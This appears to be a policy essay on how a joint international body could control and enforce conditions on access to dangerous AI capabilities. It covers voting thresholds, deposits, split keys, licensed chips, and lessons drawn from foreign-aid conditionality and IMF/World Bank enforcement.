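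Most importantly, none of these proposals gives a joint body the power to suspend access. If the regional security firm broke the rules, either OpenAI would decide whether to cut it off or it would be unclear who should. The proposals also deal mostly with cybersecurity, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has drawn up a framework for managed access to biological AI tools.

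### Why developers might join or refuse

A developer that checks customers strictly may lose some of them to a laxer rival. If both had to follow the same joint body's decisions, neither could win business by being careless. One application could also replace several separate checks, which would save developers and applicants money. A developer could also tell an angry customer, or an ally of the president, that the joint body had made the decision.

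This last advantage has a drawback for everyone else, because a company that can blame the body may put less work into its own safeguards. The agreement would have to keep developers responsible for the tasks they still performed.

Developers have strong reasons to refuse as well. The body would need to see their customer logs and details of their safeguards, which would be useful to a competitor with a seat on it. A developer could no longer favour partners who build its models into their products, and it would lose business whenever the body rejected a customer the developer wanted to keep.

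Developers have more incentive to stay outside the body as others join. If four out of five developers accept its rulings, the fifth is the only option left for every applicant the others turn away, including honest ones who would pay well. Large economies could weaken this incentive, as Macron hopes, if enough of them made membership a condition of doing business there.

The signatures on the Paris Call are weak evidence that developers would accept such a body. Anthropic and OpenAI promised more openness and better testing, but the promises carried no penalties, and the companies kept control of all decisions about their customers. It would be stronger evidence if either company agreed in advance to restore a customer it had expelled if outsiders ruled in the customer's favour.

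### Why the United States and China might join or refuse

Washington already has the power that a joint body would share. It can reverse its decisions quickly and act on intelligence it would not show to other members. President Trump has opposed new safety measures, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that he vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The US Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, but the United States was not among the first signatories.

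The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on advanced AI cannot work without countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. The U.S. government may want these allies' help enough to give them a say in who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities.

It may also want to stop customers from leaving. Agenda Digitale's *Piano d'azione cyber e AI, cosa c'è nell'agenda europea* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. In late June and early July, OpenRouter's users put about five times as much text through Chinese models as through American ones. Those users are not typical, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the figure suggests that many people have alternatives.

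A joint body could give China a voice in rules that Washington now writes alone, and perhaps some access to American models for its hospitals and power companies. China would have little reason to join the coalition that the AI companies proposed in June, which would shut adversaries out of the chip trade. But a joint body with real powers might also inspect Chinese developers or ask them to withhold open-weight models, which now win China users abroad. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from a Dutch institute, describes both China and the United States as seeking influence through technology and standards. Agenda Digitale reports that in the summer Beijing was also considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, including open-weight ones. If so, China may care more about controlling access to its own models than about sharing control through a joint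 body.

The two governments might find it easier to start with a narrow arrangement, such as warning each other when a dangerous tool has leaked. In September, they discussed a channel for AI concerns. Britain may offer a wider setting in 2027, when it leads the G20, which includes both countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement there.

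American companies run the strongest models, so a body without the United States would have little access to grant or refuse. If only China stayed out, the body could still control access to the American models, but a rejected applicant could download a Chinese one.

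## How a joint body could hold the conditions

A joint body holds the conditions of access only if it can cut off a user even when the developer or a member government wants that user to keep access. None of the 2026 proposals explains how it would do this, but contracts, cryptography and designs for AI chips provide most of what it would need.

An access body might have five members: an American agency, a European agency, an association of developers, a group of power and water companies, and a university. A regional security firm that tests power companies might ask it for permission to build exploits with a model that OpenAI hosts. If the members decided everything about the firm case by case, anyone who wanted a different answer would know whom to lobby. The members can make lobbying harder by agreeing on as many rules as possible before they know which firms the rules will help or hurt.

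### Fixing the rules before anyone applies

The members would first publish who qualifies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did before it opened its reserve of reactor fuel. They would also publish the consequences of each kind of breach. Comcast staff writing for Aspen Digital ask for misuse thresholds, enforcement duties and consequences that everyone knows beforehand. A schedule might say that one test outside the client's written permission suspends access for 14 days, and that a second ends it. A member could then be lenient with a favoured customer only by visibly breaking the body's rule.

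The members must not be able to rewrite the schedule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the similar problem of how rival states could share control of rules built into AI chips. In their basic design, every state in a small group must sign a change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend the current set, so no single state can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. The access body could copy this by requiring all five votes to change the criteria and three to extend them.

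Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant member then determines how strict the rules can become. If tests showed that a model could help design pathogens, one member could block tighter criteria. Their companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests a partial remedy in which a smaller majority could adjust a number within a range that everyone has already accepted. Three members might then raise the required number of certified testers from two to four, but could not abolish the requirement.

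### Access that runs out

The firm's access would last for three months and then stop unless the body renewed it. The firm's friends therefore couldn't preserve its access by delaying a decision, as they could if access were open-ended and somebody had to cut the firm off.

Petrie and Aarne propose the same device for chips, which would stop working without a fresh licence. They point out that an operator can ignore new rules until its licence expires, but that very short licences burden everyone.

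Frequent renewals also give the body more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each member approves a sound user 90% of the time and judges afresh at every renewal. If renewal needed all five votes, only 12% of sound users would get through a year of quarterly renewals. If it needed three votes, about 97% would. Even with a three-vote rule, it would be better to make renewal nearly automatic for a firm that has filed its reports and has no proven breaches, and to require any member who objects to name the condition the firm missed.

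The body also needs a plan for deadlock, because otherwise every user would lose access on the day the members failed to meet. A majority could extend all current permissions for another month, as in Aarne and Petrie's design. They also describe a restrictive set of fallback rules that a chip could switch to when its current rules expire. Similarly, the security firm would drop back to the ordinary hosted model, which refuses most exploit work but can still help the firm's staff read code.

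### Deposits and findings of fact

The firm could also leave a deposit with an escrow agent, a third party that holds money and releases it on agreed terms. Suppose the firm could save $30,000 by testing a network before the client's written permission arrives, and the body would catch one such breach in four. The shortcut would no longer be worthwhile if the deposit exceeded $120,000, the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If the body would catch only one breach in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $300,000. A firm that was caught would also lose future access, so the deposit could be somewhat smaller.

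A deposit works much better against carelessness than against serious crime. If a gang expected $5 million from a ransomware attack and faced the same one-in-four chance of detection, only a deposit of more than $20 million would deter it, and no honest small firm could afford that. Even $120,000 would be hard for a start-up to raise. An insurer could guarantee the sum for a fee, and would then have its own reason to check how the start-up handles the model.

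Before the agent pays out or access stops, somebody has to establish what happened. In the substation case, an investigator would compare OpenAI's logs with the client's letter to determine whether the tester directed the model at an address the letter did not cover. If so, the published consequence would follow without a vote, so the members would not have to decide whether to punish an important company.

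This moves the pressure to the investigator, who would need a fixed term and no commercial ties to the firm or OpenAI. It also makes the wording of the rule very important, because a rule that counted only the letter would punish an honest mistake if the client had meant to include the substation. The schedule could give a client two days to confirm that it had intended the test, and impose a penalty only if the client did not confirm.

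### Authority is not control

OpenAI could still leave the model switched on after the body ruled that the firm must lose access, because the body would have legal authority but no physical control. The members can narrow this gap, though each step requires OpenAI to give up more.

The easiest step is a contract in which OpenAI promises to carry out the body's rulings and pays a fixed sum for each day it does not. OpenAI could put that money in escrow at the start, so the body could collect it without first winning a lawsuit. A developer might still choose to pay in order to keep a very large customer. A contract also could not make OpenAI defy a lawful order from the US government.

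A stronger arrangement would require every request from the firm to carry a digital pass signed by at least three of the five members, and OpenAI's servers would reject requests without one. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does a similar check on chip updates. It ignores signatures from anyone unauthorised, counts each authorised signer only once, and accepts the update if enough of them have signed. OpenAI could rewrite its servers to skip the check, but several engineers would probably know, and an auditor could check for this by comparing the server logs with the body's list of valid passes.

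Companies already use joint approval internally. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights, and it has recommended that nobody at an AI company have standing access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Both people work for the same company, so this protects against a rogue employee but not against a decision by the company. The access body could ask for one of the two approvers to be its own officer, but this would help only if the company had no other way to access the weights.

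### Splitting a key

The members could go further and each hold part of the key that decrypts the model's weights. Nobody could use the weights until enough members had contributed their parts.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret number into any number of pieces so that a chosen number of pieces recovers it, while one fewer reveals nothing about it. The mathematics is fairly simple and relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

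Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of the five members should be able to recover it. Somebody picks a random parabola with height 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + 3x². Each member gets its height at one point from x = 1 to 5, so the five heights are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three members can work out the parabola and read off the 7. Two members can't, because a parabola through their two points could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime, so that two pieces don't narrow the possibilities at all.

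Shamir thought this method suited people who distrust each other but have to cooperate, and he warned that giving each of them a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". The method also lets a group replace all the pieces without changing the secret, which makes pieces stolen earlier useless. It can also give some members more pieces than others. A group could use this to give a large funder extra weight, though that would be unwise.

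#### How the internet's root key works

A system of this kind has protected part of the internet for years. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check a chain of digital signatures showing that nobody has altered the answer. The chain begins with one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices inside guarded buildings.

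According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), using one of these devices requires three of seven officers who hold physical keys to safe deposit boxes. Rebuilding the key that encrypts the backups requires five of seven other people. At least seven trusted people in four different roles must take part to reach and use the equipment.

IANA puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, if the officers are dishonest independently of each other, the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4%, so the officers alone would not give that level of protection. Most of the protection comes from also needing administrators, witnesses and people who control the safes. An access body could do the same by requiring an auditor and a member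 of the developer's staff alongside the five members.

The officers still do not control the root key. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of them explains that ICANN staff do the signing while the officers watch. The officers could stop the signing by refusing to turn up, but they can't sign anything themselves. Both buildings are in the United States, so the US government could keep foreign officers out. The European agency would be in the same position if the model ran on American servers. Equipment can also fail, as when a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by two days. Such a delay matters little for a scheduled event but would matter a great deal during a cyberattack.

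#### What a developer could still do

A split key doesn't control access to the weights if OpenAI keeps another copy, and a company that trained a model normally has one. Once enough members combine their pieces, whoever runs the computer they use also has the whole key, unless a protected device uses the key and then destroys it.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for several parties to train and run a model together without the full weights ever being in one place. Each party holds one section of the weights, and the sections change at intervals in ways that cancel out while the model runs, so sections stolen at different times would not fit together. This would give a joint body real control, but the parties would have to cooperate from the start of training, because the method cannot remove a copy that OpenAI already has.

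The body could also control a model through the chips that run it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could encrypt a model so that only certain other chips could run it, and that could block some computations without a current licence. With such chips, the body could stop a model even in a building it had never entered. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer started work on them, these chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace ordinary ones in the most advanced AI work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

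Protected hardware can also fail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that today's most advanced protected systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised.

| Arrangement | What the body holds | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A right to sue | Ignore a ruling and argue in court |
| Contract with money in escrow | The developer's deposit | Ignore a ruling and lose the money |
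| Signed credentials | The power to withhold a signature | Reprogram its servers to skip the check |
| Split key to the weights | Pieces of the key | Run another copy |
| Licensed chips | The power to let a licence lapse | Use older chips, or break the protection |

The closest thing to a practical test was a small trial by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. Once everything was set up, the evaluation took under two hours. The questions and the model, GPT-2, were already public, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on joint rules for one evaluation and enforce them,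 which is much easier than running a service for thousands of customers.

These technical locks can also only block access, not compel it. Members can stop a firm from using the model by withholding their signatures, but their signatures cannot force OpenAI to serve a firm it has expelled. To restore access against OpenAI's wishes, the body would need another company to run a copy of the model held in escrow. Thieves would then have a second place to steal the model from, and OpenAI would presumably resist. For the next few years, signed credentials backed by a contract and a deposit are probably the most that a developer would accept.

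### Five votes on an applicant

When an application needs judgement, the members have to vote, and the number of votes required for approval matters a lot. Suppose each member approves a sound applicant with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to admit | Sound applicants admitted | Dangerous applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
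| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| Five of five | 59% | 0.001% |

If approval requires three of the five votes, the body does much better than any member would alone, because three members rarely make the same mistake. Requiring all five votes makes it extremely safe but turns away 41% of the people it is meant to help.

If 50 of 1,000 applicants were dangerous, a body that required three votes would admit about 942 of the 950 sound ones and, on average, less than 0.5 dangerous ones. If it required five votes, it would admit about 561 sound ones and almost no dangerous ones. The stricter rule would therefore turn away roughly 890 more sound applicants for each additional dangerous one it kept out. That could be worth it for a model that helps design pathogens, but probably not for one that finds software flaws, because many of the sound applicants turned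 away would have been repairing systems that attackers can reach.

#### Why unanimity can backfire

These figures assume that members vote according to what they see. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to. The paper studied juries and found that requiring every juror to agree can raise both the chance of convicting an innocent person and the chance of acquitting a guilty one.

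The same reasoning applies to the access body. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only when the other four have approved. Suppose the university has doubts about an applicant. It can reason that its vote matters only if the other four saw good evidence, and that its doubts are then probably mistaken, so it approves.

In the example, one applicant in twenty is dangerous, so the odds start at 19 to 1 in the applicant's favour. Each honest approval multiplies them by nine, and the university's own evidence against the applicant divides them by nine. If the other four approve honestly, the odds are still almost 14,000 to 1 that the applicant is sound. The university would vote no only if it thought admitting a dangerous applicant was 14,000 times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

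The other members can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals weaker evidence that an applicant is sound. If all five think a dangerous admission is 19 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, then in equilibrium a member with doubts approves about half the time. The body would then admit only 77% of sound applicants and 5% of dangerous ones, and both figures are worse than if it required three votes. When three votes are enough, a member's vote matters only if the other four split evenly. Their evidence then cancels out, so the member does best to rely on its own.

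*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave private evidence to each person in groups of three or six. When verdicts had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Group decisions fitted the theory less well, so the 5% figure should not be taken as a forecast. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to include mistrials and discussion between jurors. Members of an access body would surely talk before voting, and a member who described its doubts would give the others evidence that a vote alone would not. The body could encourage this by requiring each member to write down its reasons before seeing how the others had voted.

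### Suspending a user

A vote to suspend differs from a vote to admit because the firm already has the tool. If the body waits for a third member to be convinced, a real attacker can keep using the tool, but acting on a single complaint will cut off many honest users.

Suppose each member raises a false alarm about a sound user with probability 0.1. Real breaches may be hard to see, so suppose also that each member recognises a breach only half the time.

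| Votes needed to suspend | Sound users suspended at one review | Sound users suspended at least once in 12 reviews | Real breaches caught at one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Two | 8.1% | 64% | 81% |
| Three | 0.86% | 10% | 50% |

The body needs a lower threshold for suspending access than for granting it, because evidence of a breach usually reaches some members before others and a mistaken suspension is easier to undo than an attack. If members were as good at recognising breaches as they are at judging applicants, requiring three votes would catch 99% of breaches, and the body could use the same rule for both decisions.

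Even two votes would be too few for a long suspension, since almost two-thirds of honest users would lose access within a year of monthly reviews. The body could therefore let two members suspend a user for 72 hours and require three votes to extend the suspension. If nobody changed their mind, each review would suspend only 0.86% of honest users for longer than that. Investigators could use the three days to get the client's letter, which should make real breaches easier for the other members to recognise. Voting only after a specific alert, instead of every month, would also help, because every unnecessary vote is another chance of a false alarm.

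### Two members with one sponsor

These figures assume that the members make mistakes independently. Suppose the university and the group of power and water companies both receive most of their money from one developer, and both vote to admit a large but dangerous customer because the developer wants it admitted. Admission takes three votes, so the customer gets in if any of the other three members makes a mistake. The chance of admission rises from 0.86% to 27%.

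Requiring four votes would cut the 27% to 2.8%. But the same two members could then block any applicant the sponsor disliked, such as a competitor's partner, because the other three could never reach four votes. Under a three-vote rule, two members can neither admit nor reject anyone by themselves, which is a good reason to prefer that rule for most capabilities and to put more effort into keeping members' money separate.

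The two-vote suspension rule is the most exposed, since the sponsor's pair could suspend any user on their own. The body could require the two votes to come from members with different sponsors. The pair would then need at least one of the other three members to raise a false alarm against a sound user, which again happens 27% of the time. That is still high, and those three votes would also be enough to continue the suspension. The body could therefore count members with the same sponsor as one vote when it decides whether to continue. At least two of the other three members would then have to raise a false alarm, which happens 2.8% of the time.

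Relying on the same checks, like pressure, can make members vote alike. If all five members rely on the same identity check, a forged passport will fool all of them, and the body will be hardly safer than one member. Having members check different things would help. For example, the European agency could look at ownership and the university at technical skill.

### Appeals, liability and money

A suspended user should be able to appeal to people who did not take part in the original decision. Suppose three outside panellists each recognise a sound user 90% of the time and decide by majority. Of 1,000 sound users, the two-vote rule would wrongly suspend about 81, and the panel would restore about 79 of them. If the panellists recognised dangerous users equally well, they would wrongly restore about 3% of those. These results depend on the panel having evidence that the members lacked, such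 as the client's explanation of who owned the substation. A panel that read only the original file would tend to repeat the mistake.

Appeals also need a deadline. A correct decision after six weeks might be of little use to a firm in the middle of a test, so a panel could have five working days to decide, after which a temporary suspension would end.

Each party has to be liable for the tasks it performs. The contract could bar customers from suing OpenAI for obeying the body, while leaving OpenAI responsible for the safety of the model, for carrying out rulings correctly, and for its own breaches. The body would pay for its own mistakes, perhaps up to a fixed amount. If a three-day suspension cost a user $15,000, and 8.1% of sound users were suspended at each review, the average cost would be about $1,200 per sound user per review, which is another reason to hold few reviews.

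If the body had to pay only for dangerous users it admitted, its members would reject anyone they were unsure about. It should therefore also have to pay something for wrongful rejections and suspensions. According to the paper published by Aspen Digital, governments gave researchers legal protection and sometimes paid for repairs as the rules on disclosing flaws became accepted, and early access to models will need similar support. Legal protection for members who act in good faith would make sense, provided the body itself could still be sued.

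The body's income should not depend on its decisions. Applicants could pay the same fee whether they succeed or fail, and forfeited deposits could go to repairing open-source software, since a body that kept the money would gain from finding breaches. Members could pay several years ahead, so that a threat to stop paying would take time to have an effect. If five funders contributed equally and the body held a year's spending in reserve, the reserve could cover the loss of one funder for five years. If one government paid 60% of the budget and then left, the same reserve would last 20 months.

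### Emergencies

During an attack, OpenAI should be able to block the user immediately, because its systems will detect the requests first. It would have to tell the body within an hour, and the block would end after a day unless two members with different sponsors confirmed it, so OpenAI could not use an emergency to remove a customer permanently.

Some applicants may also need access urgently. A hospital that discovers an intruder in its network at night can't wait two weeks for a decision, and letting one member on duty approve strangers would admit a dangerous applicant 10% of the time. The body could instead approve several emergency response companies in advance. The hospital would call one of them, and the company would use the model on its behalf. The hospital would get help within hours without ever having access to the model itself.

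A government order is harder to plan for. If the Commerce Secretary told OpenAI to cut off all foreigners again, the members could withhold signatures or pay out deposits, but neither would restore the European users' access. The contract could require OpenAI to tell the joint body about such an order as far as the law allowed, and the body could publish a list of the users who had lost access despite meeting its conditions.

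## Do conditions hold better when an intermediary keeps them?

An access body might never cut off a customer, even if it has the logs, votes and signing keys to do so. Supporters of a joint body think it would cut off customers who break the conditions, because it loses no revenue when a customer leaves. They expect customers to know this and comply. Critics reply that powerful members will reverse any decision they dislike, so a customer those members support has little to fear.

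Economists have debated a similar question about foreign aid for decades. Donors often give money on condition that a government carries out reforms, then struggle to enforce the condition. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list four obstacles: recipients evade or ignore the conditions, threats of sanctions are not fully credible, donors compete with each other, and monitoring is expensive. An intermediary mainly makes threats more credible. It does little to reduce evasion or the cost of monitoring, and it helps with competition only if rival suppliers join too.

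### The Samaritan's dilemma

The Samaritan's dilemma is the problem of a giver who prefers to keep giving even after a breach, so nobody believes its threat to stop. *Samaritan Agents?* (Hagen, 2003) traces the idea to the economist James Buchanan, who described it in 1975 as a major problem of modern welfare states. In aid, stopping the money hurts the poor people it was meant to help. Berlinschi (2014) writes that the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, almost never cancels a programme, even when the borrower has obviously broken the terms. A less generous explanation, which she also mentions, is that a borrower who gets no new money may be unable to repay its old loans.

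An example with made-up numbers illustrates the dilemma. A developer gives a security firm access to a powerful model on condition that the firm adopts safeguards, such as limiting which of its staff can use it. Access is worth 10 to the firm, and the safeguards reduce its payoff by 3. The developer gets 4 if the firm uses the model safely, 1 if the firm uses it unsafely, and 0 if it cuts the firm off. The firm first decides whether to adopt the safeguards, and the developer, who can see what the firm has done, then decides whether to cut it off.

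If the firm skips the safeguards, the developer gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by cutting the firm off, so it carries on. The firm can predict this, so it skips the safeguards and gets 10, rather than the 10 − 3 = 7 it would get by complying. The developer gets 1, but it would have got 4 if the firm had believed the threat to cut it off.

Now suppose the developer lets an agent decide whether to cut the firm off after a breach. The agent values unsafe use at −1, perhaps because it also cares about the people an attack would harm. It values cutting the firm off at 0, so it does that after a breach. The firm would now get nothing by breaching, so it complies and gets 7. The developer gets 4, 3 more than when it made the decision itself.

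This works only if the developer delegates the decision, meaning that it cannot easily reverse the agent's choice. Suppose restoring the firm's access would lower the developer's payoff by 0.5, through lawyers' fees and embarrassment. After a breach the developer will restore access, because 1 − 0.5 is still more than 0. The firm expects this and skips the safeguards, so the developer ends up with 0.5 and would have done better without an agent.

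| Who decides after a breach | What would happen to the firm's access | What the firm does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It continues | Skips the safeguards | 1 |
| An agent, and a reversal costs more than 1 | It ends | Takes the safeguards | 4 |
| An agent, and a reversal costs 0.5 | It ends, and the developer restores it | Skips the safeguards | 0.5 |

A threat to disconnect a customer works only if the principal would lose more by reversing the disconnection than it would gain by keeping that customer connected, and some customers matter much more to it than others. If a reversal loses the principal 2, the threat works against an ordinary customer worth 1 but fails against a favoured one worth 5. Supporters and critics of delegation could therefore both be right, about different customers. An access body might enforce its conditions well only against firms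 without powerful backers.

### How certain the threat has to be

Even an uncertain threat of losing access can make the firm comply. If it skips the safeguards and has a chance q of losing everything, it can expect 10 × (1 − q), which is less than the 7 it gets by complying if q is above 30%. An agent can therefore keep this firm compliant even if members occasionally overrule it. But q also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the body notices only half of all breaches, it must uphold at least 60% of its cut-offs. If it notices only a quarter, the firm still does better by skipping the safeguards even if every cut-off is upheld, because q is then only 25%.

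The threat is also weaker if the firm has an outside option, which is what it can get without the body, such as another supplier or an open-weight model. If that option is worth 5, the firm loses only half as much when it is cut off, so the chance of a cut-off has to be above 60% instead of 30% for the threat to work. If the option is worth 8, the firm would rather leave than pay for the safeguards, and no threat works.

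A developer with many customers might manage without an agent, because cutting off one customer can deter the others from being careless. With two careless customers, it gets 1 from each, for a total of 2. If it cuts off one and the other then takes the safeguards, it gets 0 + 4 = 4. This works only if the remaining customer hears about the cut-off and believes it would be treated the same way. Developers rarely announce which customers they have suspended, so publishing suspensions, with the customer's name removed if necessary, could make their own threats more believable. However, the World Bank has dozens of borrowers who could learn from one another's punishment, and by Berlinschi's account it still almost never cancels.

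### A tougher agent, or a kinder one

Svensson (1997), in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, considers a donor that gives more where people are poorer. A government that expects this has little incentive to reduce poverty, since success would bring it less aid. The donor could promise more money to governments that do well, but when the time came it would rather help the countries in greatest need. Svensson shows that everyone might be better off if the donor delegated part of its budget to an international agency that was less averse to poverty than the donor itself.

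Many countries do something similar with interest rates. As Hagen points out, a society can gain by leaving monetary policy to a central bank that worries more about inflation, and less about unemployment, than the society does. People then believe the bank when it promises to keep prices stable.

Hagen finds that the tougher agent is not always the right one. In his model, a donor divides a fixed budget between two countries after each has decided how much to invest. If the donor aims to leave both equally well off, a country that raises its income by $100 keeps only $50, because the donor responds by moving aid to the other country. Both countries therefore invest less than they would if the donor had fixed the amounts beforehand.

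Suppose a dollar of aid does four times as much good in one country as in the other. The donor should care most about investment in the country where aid works badly, because making up for anything that country fails to produce would take a lot of aid. With convenient values for the other numbers in Hagen's formula, the two countries together produce the most when that country ends up with two-thirds of the total, measured by the aid needed to provide it. If the donor would have split the total evenly, it should pick an agent who cares more about inequality than it does. If it would have given that country 72%, it should pick an agent who cares less, as Svensson recommends. If it would have chosen two-thirds anyway, it gains nothing by delegating.

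Small water companies are probably the nearest equivalent in AI access. If such a company expects to lose an access body's free help once its security improves, it has less reason to improve. A body that cared only about the most skilled users would make this worse, and one that let the company keep most of the help would do better. But a body that always rescued the least secure operator would give every operator a reason to stay insecure. Appointing someone stricter therefore isn't a general solution, although it works in the simple example with one firm.

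Hagen also finds that delegation never does as well as a promise the donor could not break, because the agent still hands out money after seeing what the recipients have done. A donor also has to choose among existing charities and international agencies, and may not find one with exactly the right preferences. The founders of an access body would have more freedom because they would be setting up a new one, but its members would bring their own preferences.

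### Making recipients compete for a fixed sum

Svensson later proposed a way to make threats believable without a tougher agent. He starts from the fact that a parliament or head office commits a sum of aid to each country, and local staff later decide whether to pay it out. By then the money usually has no other use, so the agency gains nothing by withholding it. Staff also have reasons to spend. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) cites research on Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months. Only 2% of the Sida staff interviewed thought that promotions depended on how their past projects had performed.

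If this account is right, payments should be unrelated to reform. Svensson studied data from 200 structural adjustment programmes, which lend money in return for economic reforms, and found no correlation between the share of the promised money that donors paid out and whether the government had reformed. He calls this evidence preliminary. It is consistent with spending having become a goal in itself, but also with donors paying because they pitied the poor or wanted to please an ally.

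*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) proposes committing one sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to how well each performs compared with the others. The donor then has a reason to refuse money to one country, because it goes to another that will use it better. Comparison also helps the donor judge effort. If every country's exports fall in the same year, the cause is probably a world recession, but if one country's exports fall while its neighbours' rise, its government is more likely to be at fault.

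In the example with the security firm, suppose the developer has only one place to offer and a careful firm is waiting for it. After a breach, the developer can keep the careless firm and get 1, or replace it and get 4, so it will replace the firm. The first firm knows this and takes the safeguards, so the developer doesn't need an agent.

However, places on a hosted model are not scarce in the way aid money is. Unless the developer is short of computing power, it can serve both firms and get 1 + 4 = 5, so the careless one keeps its access. To make places scarce, an access body would have to cap the number of users, which would shut out defenders who have done nothing wrong. A tight cap might be acceptable for the most dangerous capabilities, which few people should have anyway, but it would be strange for ordinary tools that find software flaws.

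Svensson expected other objections. Recipients might collude so that none of them has to try very hard. Their income might also become harder to predict, although he argues that comparing them could reduce uncertainty when the same shocks hit them all. Managers in aid agencies might resist losing their discretion. He suggests that a donor could limit the drawbacks by putting only part of its budget into the contest. In security work, competing for places also gives firms a reason to hide useful discoveries from each other, whereas Project Glasswing asked its partners to share what they found.

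### Deciding jointly, and paying for firmness

*The Political Economy of Multilateral Aid Funds*, by Dreher, Simon and Valasek, offers the best theoretical support for a body with several members. It models donors who pool money in a fund and bargain over who gets it after the recipients have made their investments. The bargain tends to favour whatever produces the most in total, so recipients compete by investing more in their own administration. Deciding together can therefore make donors more credible, even if none of them is especially tough. Competition is stronger when the fund decides by majority, which is a further reason, besides majority rule's lower error rate, for letting three of an access body's five members decide.

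The argument assumes that donors stay in the fund once they have joined. A donor that can leave, or help its favoured recipient through another channel, has not really committed itself. Other channels are common. An earlier version of the paper, Simon et al. (2016), counted at least nine multilateral funds for climate aid alone, each with its own rules, alongside funds that individual governments run. Access bodies could multiply in the same way if the United States, Europe and the developers each set one up.

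Someone could also pay the provider to enforce its conditions. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, proposes payments to the donor that depend on the policies the recipient adopts, and shows that they can restore the credibility of a conditional programme. In the example, it would be enough to promise the developer 1.5 whenever it cuts off a firm after a proven breach, because the developer would prefer 1.5 to the 1 it gets by carrying on. The firm would then take the safeguards, and nobody would have to pay. A penalty of more than 1 for carrying on after a breach would have the same effect, and a deposit from the developer held in escrow would work in roughly this way. Unlike the penalty, the payment gives the developer a reason to report breaches that never happened, so someone else would have to establish the facts.

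### The World Bank and the IMF

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, provide the best available test of whether a joint body can resist pressure from its own members. Many governments jointly own both institutions, and the United States is the largest shareholder in each. Both attach conditions to their loans.

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. He measured a country's influence with rich patrons by the American aid it received, its membership of postcolonial institutions and its votes at the UN. The IMF suspended programmes more often in influential countries, because they broke their conditions more often, but it ended those suspensions sooner. Stone concludes that the IMF's threats lacked credibility because donor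 governments stepped in to prevent strict enforcement.

The IMF did act on these breaches, but the patrons' influence showed in how quickly the borrower got its programme back. A short suspension can be as useless as none. Suppose the security firm's 10 is the value of a year's access, and it has to pay the 3 for safeguards at the start. If it skips them and the body immediately suspends it for three months, it saves 3 and loses only 2.5. The suspension would have to last more than about 3.6 months for the firm to lose more than it saved. A patron could therefore let the body suspend the firm publicly, then quietly get it readmitted soon afterwards. If two members of an access body could suspend a user for 72 hours but three had to agree to continue the suspension, a clever patron would concentrate on the vote to continue.

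Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since countries with rich friends may get help fixing whatever went wrong and so earn an early return. Research on the World Bank suggests that this is not the whole story. Among the 97 countries that received the Bank's structural adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005, the amounts paid out depended less on economic performance if the government voted with the United States at the UN. Economic performance is a rough measure of whether a government has kept its promises, since a drought can hurt the economy of one that has. But droughts are unlikely to explain this pattern, because they don't depend on whether a country agrees with the United States.

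The timing of payments gives stronger evidence. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Kersting and Kilby (2014) studied World Bank loans for investment projects. As a competitive election approached, the money arrived faster if the borrowing government sided with the United States at the UN and more slowly if it did not. Governments friendly with Washington might also be better managed in general, but it is hard to see why their management would improve just before an election while other governments' management got worse.

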